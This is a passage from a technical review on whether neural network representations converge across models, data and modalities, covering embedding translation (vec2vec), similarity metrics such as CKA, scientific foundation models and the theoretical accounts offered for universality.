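Two years later, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) qualified the pessimistic reading in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* Their experiments led them to attribute most of the variation in how well vector spaces match to small corpora and insufficient training, whereas researchers had previously blamed differences between languages. Vectors trained on little text are worse and therefore match poorly. This explanation is convincing for languages with little written text, but it mainly concerns the amount of text and training and does not account for the failure across domains.

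### Translating between text-embedding models

Modern embedding models represent a whole passage as a vector instead of a single word. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis for these models. They conjecture that networks trained with the same objective and kind of input, but different data and architectures, converge so closely that one can learn to translate between their representations without any matched pairs of embeddings from the same text.

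Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, uses separate adapters to map the vectors of two models into a common space and back out. The translator is trained against discriminators so that translated vectors resemble genuine ones. Other loss terms penalize it when a vector translated there and back doesn't return to where it started, or when translation changes the inner products between vectors. They trained each translator on a million passages for one model and a million different passages for the other, taken from questions and Wikipedia answers.

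Each translator was tested on the vectors of new passages. A translation counted as correct if the vector nearest to it in the other model belonged to the same passage. The table shows the share of correct translations for five of the twenty translators between text models. There were 8,192 candidates for the Wikipedia passages and the medical records, and 800 for the tweets.

| Translation | Wikipedia | Tweets | Medical records |
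|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Granite to GTR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| GTE to GTR | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The perfect scores in the top row are weak evidence of convergence. GTE, Stella and E5 are all built on BERT, an older language model, and the vectors of GTE and Stella already matched perfectly on Wikipedia without translation. The other rows are stronger evidence because they pair models with different foundations, whose untranslated vectors almost never matched.

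Of the domains in this study, medical records come closest to being absent from the translator's training data. Accuracy drops from 82% to 1% on these records, but 1% is still about 80 times better than guessing, so the two models share some structure even here. The drop has several possible causes. The models have seen little medical language, so they may represent it differently. The translator learned only from Wikipedia text. Hospital notes also resemble one another, which makes it harder to pick out the right one. Testing a translator trained on medical text would help to separate these explanations.

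Translation was also worse when one model had learned from images. Between 0 and 35% of matches were correct when translating into CLIP's space, depending on the text model, and between 0 and 72% in the other direction. CLIP's text vectors are trained to match photographs, so they are less likely to keep information that a photograph can't show.

Successful translation does not establish alignment in the strict sense, because vec2vec uses non-linear networks that could undo far more than a rotation. Later work suggests that non-linear networks are unnecessary. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations instead. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) compares both methods with a new one on the same Wikipedia questions and answers. It reports the fraction of wrong candidates that lie closer than the right one, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This fraction was 0.41 for vec2vec,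 with wide variation, 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec and 0.0000 for the new method. vec2vec's poor average is probably due to unstable training, since Jha and colleagues had to run it several times and keep the best result.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* also reports that, across pairs of data types from seven scientific domains, two sets of vectors were easier to match without paired examples when their geometry was more similar. These methods rely on similarity that already exists, so failed matches are as informative as successful ones about how alike the two sets are.

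### Overlapping web data

Many of these models were trained on fairly similar data. BERT was trained largely on English Wikipedia. GTR is built on T5, which was trained on a filtered web crawl that includes Wikipedia pages. Jha and colleagues tested their translators on Wikipedia text, which is probably where the models' training data overlap most.

Vision datasets also overlap. At least six of the seven web collections used to train the CLIP models came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some are filtered versions of the same pool. ImageNet-1K is essentially a subset of ImageNet-21K. Finding that models trained on such datasets are about equally universal therefore does not show that the data are irrelevant.

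Bansal and colleagues' stitching experiment showed that even networks trained on separate samples from one source can be nearly interchangeable, so removing duplicates would not be enough. Two crawls with no pages in common could still contain the same mixture of news, shopping and encyclopaedia articles. The main confound is therefore the common source, and only data of a different kind would remove it. The matching failed when Søgaard and colleagues used such data.

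Recent models may also be similar partly because people now build and train them in much the same way. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count common representations among the universal phenomena that such a theory should explain. They observe that these phenomena have appeared more often as the field has scaled up and converged on best practices.

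None of the language model studies discussed here measured how much of the agreement comes from overlapping text. For now, their results are good evidence that models trained on broadly similar text converge, but we can't infer much from them about models whose texts contain different features.

### Molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific models allow a cleaner comparison because their training sets are better documented and often cover different kinds of matter. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last hidden layers of 59 models. Some take molecules written as strings of characters as input, some take the positions of atoms in space, and others take the sequences or structures of proteins. The main similarity score was a variant of CKA restricted to near neighbours.

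Models given small molecules as strings and models given them as atomic positions had more similar representations than language and vision models have for captions and photographs, probably because the two inputs carry almost the same information. A string specifies which atoms are bonded to which, and the bonds largely determine a molecule's lowest-energy shape. The molecules in the test set were close to those shapes. For proteins, the similarity between sequence and structure models was nearly twice that of the best string and position pairs for small molecules. Edamadaka and colleagues connect this with evidence that sequence models implicitly learn how proteins fold.

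On familiar kinds of material, the training dataset mattered more than the architecture. Many of the models predict a material's energy and the forces on its atoms. Among these, an eSEN model and an EquiformerV2 model both trained on the OMat24 dataset agreed more closely than two eSEN models, one trained on OMat24 and the other on MPtrj.

It is unclear which aspect of the dataset reduced the alignment. OMat24 and MPtrj contain different structures, and their energy labels come from quantum calculations with different settings. The difference in labels may itself have reduced the alignment.

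Edamadaka and colleagues also found that the better a model predicted energies in OMat24, the more closely its representations matched those of the best model, UMA. They interpret this as convergence on a common representation of physical reality. But UMA was trained partly on OMat24, and other models trained on OMat24 have an advantage at predicting its energies, so the trend may partly reflect shared training data. The trend also appeared among models of one family as they grew larger, where shared data is a weaker explanation.

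Models can perform well without learning similar representations. MACE-OFF, trained on small organic molecules, predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation was only weakly similar to those of the other strong models. It differed even from that of MACE-MP, a model of very similar design trained on materials. Edamadaka and colleagues regard MACE-OFF's representation as a local optimum that transfers poorly, and point out that Orb V3, whose representation is close to those of the other models, does better on a more varied set of molecules. Alternatively, MACE-OFF may encode what its own molecules and labels require, while the materials models encode something else.

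On inputs far from their training data, the models grouped by architecture instead of by training set. Edamadaka and colleagues tested them on large molecules from a dataset called OMol25, which most of the materials models had not been trained on, and nearly all the models performed poorly. Their representations contained very similar but incomplete information, and their agreement reflects a common failure to represent the relevant details. A network whose training data lack a feature has learned nothing in particular about it, so its response depends mostly on its architecture.

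### Which layers and features survive

In vision, the most consistent pattern is that networks are more alike in their early layers than in their late ones. Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis at three earlier points in each network. Average universality was 0.377 near the input, 0.349 in the middle and 0.243 near the end, compared with 0.196 just before the output. This agrees with the results for stitching, CKA and weights, although each average is based on a different set of dimensions. Mahner and colleagues also report no untrained baseline for the earlier layers, where much of the agreement might not require training.

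The features that recur also change with depth. Volunteers looked at the photographs with the highest loadings on a dimension and judged what they had in common. Near the input, they saw a purely conceptual theme in only 3% of the dimensions. In the layer before the output, 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by concept, or by both concept and appearance, while 78% of the least universal ones had no theme that the volunteers could identify.

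Mahner and colleagues suggest that the universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself, because models with more of them better predict human similarity judgements and neural activity in macaque visual cortex. A more mundane explanation is that most of the models had similar training targets. At least 64 of the 162 were trained to classify images into the same thousand ImageNet classes, and many others learned from captions, which also name objects. The robustness checks on the scores left out whole families of architectures but not whole datasets. The macaques had not learned ImageNet labels, which favours the first explanation, but the two are compatible because people label images with categories that matter to them, and those categories are not arbitrary.

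Conceptual dimensions are also only part of what a network represents. On average, the dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to the similarities between its representations of photographs as the universal ones did. Two networks can therefore both separate photographs of food from other photographs even though much of their geometry differs.

Across these fields, networks learn similar simple local patterns under almost any change of dataset, and even with random labels. They also share features such as object categories if both datasets contain them and both training targets depend on them. Their representations are least similar for features that were useful in training only one of the networks, such as the features of faces or the vocabulary of a medicine leaflet. These differences can affect a whole representation. Even scientific models of the same design learned less similar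 representations when their training structures and energies came from different sources.

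## What the evidence means for claims of universality

Claims that representations are universal rest mostly on similarity scores. A score compares two networks on one set of test inputs under one definition of similarity, and changing either the inputs or the definition can change the conclusion.

### The choice of test inputs

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether networks that are similar on one collection of images are also similar on another. They used 64 vision models and 23 test datasets, including images of everyday objects, flowers and aircraft, and medical images. For each dataset, they computed the CKA score of every pair of models (about 2,000 scores), then correlated these scores with those from every other dataset.

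Pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on others, with an average correlation of 0.76, but there were many exceptions. Results on aircraft and medical images matched those on almost no other dataset.

The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or model size did. Similarities among self-supervised models carried over best, and those between image classifiers and models trained on captions carried over worst. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that classifiers and caption-trained models become tuned to the categories in their labels, which may be missing from the test images. This fits the label condition, although they also mention other explanations, such as the choice of layer.

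The amount of training data seemed to matter little, but the study provides less evidence about whether the data's content matters. The main comparison included only models trained on large and varied datasets, and none of the caption-trained models had learned from ImageNet, so the effects of data and objective were hard to separate. Training on less varied data noticeably affected consistency.

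The similarity between accurate models' representations also depended on the test set. On datasets with only one kind of object, such as flowers, the most accurate models all had similar representations, but on ImageNet many pairs of accurate models did not.

### How a test set can hide a unique feature

Suppose network A encodes an animal's body length and how white its coat is, while network B encodes body length and how much snow surrounds the animal. Length has variance 1 in the test photographs, whiteness and snow each have variance v, and all three are uncorrelated. The CKA score is then 1/(1 + v²). The table shows the score for the same two networks on five test sets.

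| Test photographs | CKA |
|---|---|
| Whiteness and snow never vary | 1 |
| They vary half as much as length | 0.8 |
| They vary as much as length | 0.5 |
| They vary twice as much as length | 0.2 |
| They vary as much as length, but white animals mostly stand in snow (correlation 0.9) | 0.91 |

A test set won't reveal that two networks learned different features if those features don't vary across it, or if they always vary together. For example, if snow is the only white thing in the test set, network A's whiteness feature and network B's snow feature will respond to the same inputs and look like the same feature.

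Pictures with captions are to some extent a test set of the first kind, because people write captions about what the picture shows. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the set of Wikipedia pairs used by Huh and colleagues favours agreement. With only 1,024 pairs, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million pairs instead, the neighbour score (with k = 10) fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

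Koepke and colleagues illustrate the reason with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Captions rarely mention pose, so a finer comparison brings out features that only one kind of data contains. The score stayed stable when k grew in proportion to the collection, so they concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the contents of each category differently.

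Part of the fall comes from the score itself. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that ten neighbours cover a smaller region in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter. They found that each doubling of the test set multiplied the typical score by about 0.67 for a vision model and a language model, 0.86 for two vision models, and 0.99 for two copies of a language model trained from different random seeds. The score expected by chance would halve with each doubling. The two copies share an architecture as well as training data, so the data alone may not explain the contrast, but their scores show that two networks can keep agreeing as the comparison becomes finer.

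### Correcting for chance

Even unrelated representations usually have a CKA score above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why this matters when comparing small models with large ones.

One is width. If someone shuffles the pairs so that each photograph has a random caption, the average CKA score is

√(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of pairs and P is each representation's effective number of dimensions (the number of directions, if it varies equally in all of them). With 1,024 pairs, the score is 0.10 for two representations with 100 effective dimensions and 0.39 for two with 400. The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper models offer more opportunities for a lucky one.

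Gröger and colleagues correct for both at once. They shuffle the pairs many times, record the score of the best-matching layers each time, and set a threshold t that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s then becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), or 0 if it is below t. For example, two small models with a score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4 get 0.17, while two large models with a score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.55 get 0.11, so the raw score rises with size but the corrected score falls.

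Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between the neighbour score and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. However, the trend in CKA weakened but did not disappear, since a correlation of 0.45 is still positive.

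### Whether the agreement is only local

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Its score is the share of links that two representations' trees have in common. This score covers the whole dataset but ignores the lengths of the links.

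All 204 pairs scored above chance after calibration, and larger models generally scored higher. You et al. therefore argue that networks also converge on global structure. Agreement became much weaker when shared links had to have similar lengths. At a setting where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 39%, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell to less than 6% of their original values.

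A month later, Shi and colleagues answered both papers. They pointed out that the tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the earlier example, with the wolf at 0, the dog at 1, the cat at 3 and the jellyfish at 9, the tree consists entirely of such links. In real models, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The tree score is therefore mostly the neighbour score with k = 1, and is weak evidence of global agreement.

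Shi and colleagues object to the correction used to support the Aristotelian view. Its threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance score, and in some model families that score rises faster than the best real match as models grow. Calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 for the LLaMA-1 language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for the Pythia models. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of four families.

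They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. This seems right, because the trends are fragile. The LLaMA-1 result is based on three model sizes. In another family, BLOOMZ, normalising the activations differently reversed the trends at the middle layer, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more generally that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify which differences between representations count. Vision and language models already agree well if only differences in broad categories count, but they are far from having the same representation if stretching counts, as it does in the definition of perfect alignment.

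### Similar representations and reality

The Platonic hypothesis also holds that networks agree because they model the same reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity scores cannot establish this. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a state in a brain or a network responds to dogs, and also to horses in poor light, correlation alone doesn't determine whether it represents dogs or something that dogs and dimly lit horses have in common. Finding the same state in two networks wouldn't settle the question. The scores are therefore compatible with the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

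*Convergence Without Understanding* gives an empirical reason for the same caution. The language models it tested had more similar representations on reasoning problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA score of 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). If similarity came from modelling the world accurately, it should be higher on the problems they got right. Mathematics problems did show that pattern, so the finding is not general, but it fits the materials models, whose agreement on large molecules reflected a shared failure.

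### One representation for all capable networks

Universality can mean that all capable networks approach one representation, that they share some core representations but differ in others, or that their representations are similar only where their data and tasks are similar. Each view has serious arguments for it.

The best case for a single representation comes from Huh and colleagues. They compared 78 vision models and found that models that performed well on more tasks were more alike, while weak models differed in many ways. They also found that the distances between colours learned from text roughly match those learned from images, and that both resemble human perception.

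Their theoretical argument concerns contrastive networks, which learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. In the ideal case, the inner product of two representations equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If dogs and leashes each appear in 10% of scenes and together in 4%, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. A network that learns from photographs and one that learns from complete descriptions of the same scenes would find the same number, and hence the same geometry. Huh and colleagues expect more data, like more tasks, to narrow down the possible representations.

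The theorem of Ziyin and Chuang suggests another defence. On their view, perfect alignment is the default and only departures from it need explaining, much as physicists start from motion without friction. This approach is productive because researchers can look for the cause of each departure. But the known causes include weight decay, labels in different units and errors that depend on the input, and most real pairs of networks have at least one of these. The default has also been proved only for linear networks.

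Huh and colleagues respond to the objection that some information exists in only one kind of data. They propose that the network with the poorer input will align with the other up to a limit set by how much information the two inputs share. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased the alignment between language and vision models. They also note that the limit may not matter in practice, since CLIP, which learns only what pictures and captions have in common, does well on many purely visual tasks.

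Accepting this reply means giving up the strongest form of the claim, because if the limit is below perfect alignment, the networks will not reach a single representation, however large they become. CLIP's success shows that shared features are useful, but not that networks will reach a single representation. Koepke and colleagues also found that richer captions did not produce agreement on fine detail. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that perform many tasks, and accept that a network for predicting protein structures and one for driving a car may have little in common.

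### A shared core

A more modest idea is that networks share many parts even if their overall representations differ. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues conjectured that similar features and circuits (groups of connected neurons that compute something together) form in different networks, and called this universality. They described their evidence as anecdotal.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that the core might be a short list of attributes for each input. In their model, this list is the same for every network. Each network assigns every attribute a direction and represents an input as a weighted sum of the directions of its attributes. The directions and weights depend on the architecture, the training objective and the data. Two photographs with many attributes in common are then neighbours in every network, even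 though the exact distances differ. This would explain why the neighbour score gives stronger evidence of convergence than CKA.

To test this, they broke representations down into a few active features per input. These features were often more similar between vision and language models than the original representations were. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones. The pattern was consistent with an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have ten times the error. So even when two datasets contain the same words, a network may represent some of them poorly because they are rare in its own dataset.

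The model assumes much of what a defender of universality would want to prove, because it requires every network to give a noticeable weight to every attribute an input has. A network trained on black-and-white photographs would give colour a weight of zero, so the model does not cover such a network.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result that allows for such gaps. Two idealised agents, Alice and Bob, each model two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a hidden variable that explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, meaning that the two are independent given its value. Alice's variable is a natural latent if its value can also be worked out from either observation alone. For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium can be measured in either of two distant parts of the container, and it explains what the two parts have in common.

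The theorem states that if Alice's variable is natural, Bob's determines it, whatever variable he uses. Fixing the value of Bob's variable makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice's variable is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, so it must then be independent of itself. Only a constant can be independent of itself, so knowing Bob's variable is enough to know Alice's. If Alice's variable is not natural, Bob's may not determine it, for example if he uses X₁ itself.

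The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents may still disagree about other observations. If Alice sees photographs in colour and Bob sees them in black and white, X₁ and X₂ could be the front and back halves of an animal in shades of grey. If each half is enough to identify the species, and the species explains everything the halves have in common, then Bob's variable determines the species too. The theorem doesn't cover coat colour, because X₁ and X₂ contain only shades of grey.

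The theorem also guarantees less than alignment. One can calculate Alice's variable from Bob's, but the calculation may be complicated, and the two representations may have quite different geometries. A trained network's hidden layer also may not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Agreement only where data and tasks overlap

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) doubt that there is one best representation to converge on. An organism's Umwelt is the world as that organism perceives it, which depends on its senses and needs. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. A network's architecture, training data and objective determine its Umwelt. On this hypothesis, two systems align to the extent that these constraints overlap.

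The hypothesis predicts that the remaining differences between networks should be systematic, because each network adapts to its own constraints. If all networks were instead approaching one representation, the differences should be errors that shrink as the networks improve. Bosch and colleagues mostly cite evidence from animals and people, but they also note that many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape.

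In Guth and Ménard's networks, the weights in the early layers fell into two groups, one for random labels and one for true labels. This supports the prediction, because a failure to converge would not produce such groups. The loss of alignment in the experiment with shared and unique bits also supports it.

Almost anything can count as a constraint, which weakens the hypothesis by making it easy to fit to a result afterwards. It is also false if it means that networks agree only when they have the same tasks, because the networks that answered questions about cities became similar without having any in common. Bosch and colleagues allow for this, comparing it to light-sensitive cells evolving several times independently. They also accept that some features may be universal, such as the presence of solid obstacles, which animals can detect by sight, touch or echo.

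With these concessions, the idea of overlapping constraints is close to the idea of a shared core. The two ideas still differ on whether all networks share a single core, and scores for pairs of networks can't settle this. Suppose network A encodes shape and sound, B encodes shape and colour, and C encodes colour and sound, with all features equally strong and uncorrelated. Every pair has a CKA score of 0.5, but no feature is common to all three.

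### What larger datasets can and cannot change

Defenders of a single representation can answer that current datasets are too small, and that a feature now found in only one dataset may appear in both as they grow. This argument works if features are missing by chance. Suppose each dataset contains a random fraction p of all relevant features, and each network encodes the features in its data equally strongly. The CKA score is then about p, so it rises as the datasets cover more of the features.

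Growth does not help if something permanently keeps a feature out of a dataset. If two datasets each permanently lack a different tenth of the features, the score cannot exceed 0.89. On test inputs that vary only in the missing features, the score would be 0, even though 0.89 may look like near-agreement.

Private data are one likely source of such gaps, since a public web crawl will not include a hospital's records however large it grows. Specialised data are another, as with the network trained only on faces. Bosch and colleagues make a similar point about sensors, writing that more brain capacity and data would not give a bee human representations.

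Filtering is harder to notice because every feature may still be present. In the example with dogs and leashes, if people always mentioned a leash without a dog but mentioned only a quarter of the leashes on dogs, because these are unremarkable, the captions would mention a leash in 7% of scenes and both a dog and a leash in 1%. The logarithm would fall from 1.39 to 0.36. If people left out leashes at random, the logarithm would not change. Adding a million captions written in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. Filters that companies apply to training text could have the same effect if they remove some combinations more often than others.

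The observed trends do not establish how far representations will converge as models grow. Koepke and colleagues found that alignment with vision models levels off for recent language models. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that existing systems may resemble one another partly because developers share goals and hardware, a cause unrelated to how closely the training data reflects reality.

### Carrying a finding from one model to another

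If representations were fully universal, researchers could study one network and apply the results to all others. Because representations depend on the data and the training targets, a finding about a feature should carry over most reliably between two networks when the feature was present in both training sets and needed for both training targets. An overall similarity score is a poor guide to whether a finding will carry over, because two networks can score highly even if one of them lacks the feature.

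A linear map between two networks can appear to transfer a feature that one of them does not encode. For example, a researcher might find the direction in network A that encodes whether an animal is white, then fit a linear map from network B's representation to A's using photographs shown to both. If B does not encode coat colour, but white animals stand in snow and dark ones in forest in 95% of the photographs, the map will use B's snow feature instead, and the white-coat detector transferred to B will be right 95% of the time. Testing the detector on photographs where coat and background are unrelated would expose the mistake, because it would do no better than guessing.

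Even when two networks encode the same information, they may use it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* divided each language model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Before this point, the average CKA score between models was 0.875, about the same as between untrained networks. After it, the average was 0.274. A finding about how models encode a question may therefore transfer between models better than one about how they reach an answer.

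In the same study, a classifier was trained on one model's representations to predict whether that model's answer was correct. Applied to another model, the classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that carried this information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of a model's answers, depending on the test, so the models shared a little information about correctness but hardly relied on it.

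To confirm that a finding about how one network works also holds in a second, researchers therefore need to intervene in the second network, for example by removing the supposed feature and checking whether the output changes as it did in the first. Landau and Keren recommend this kind of analysis because what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. Intervention is most needed when the second network's training data are secret, because researchers then cannot check whether the data contained the feature.
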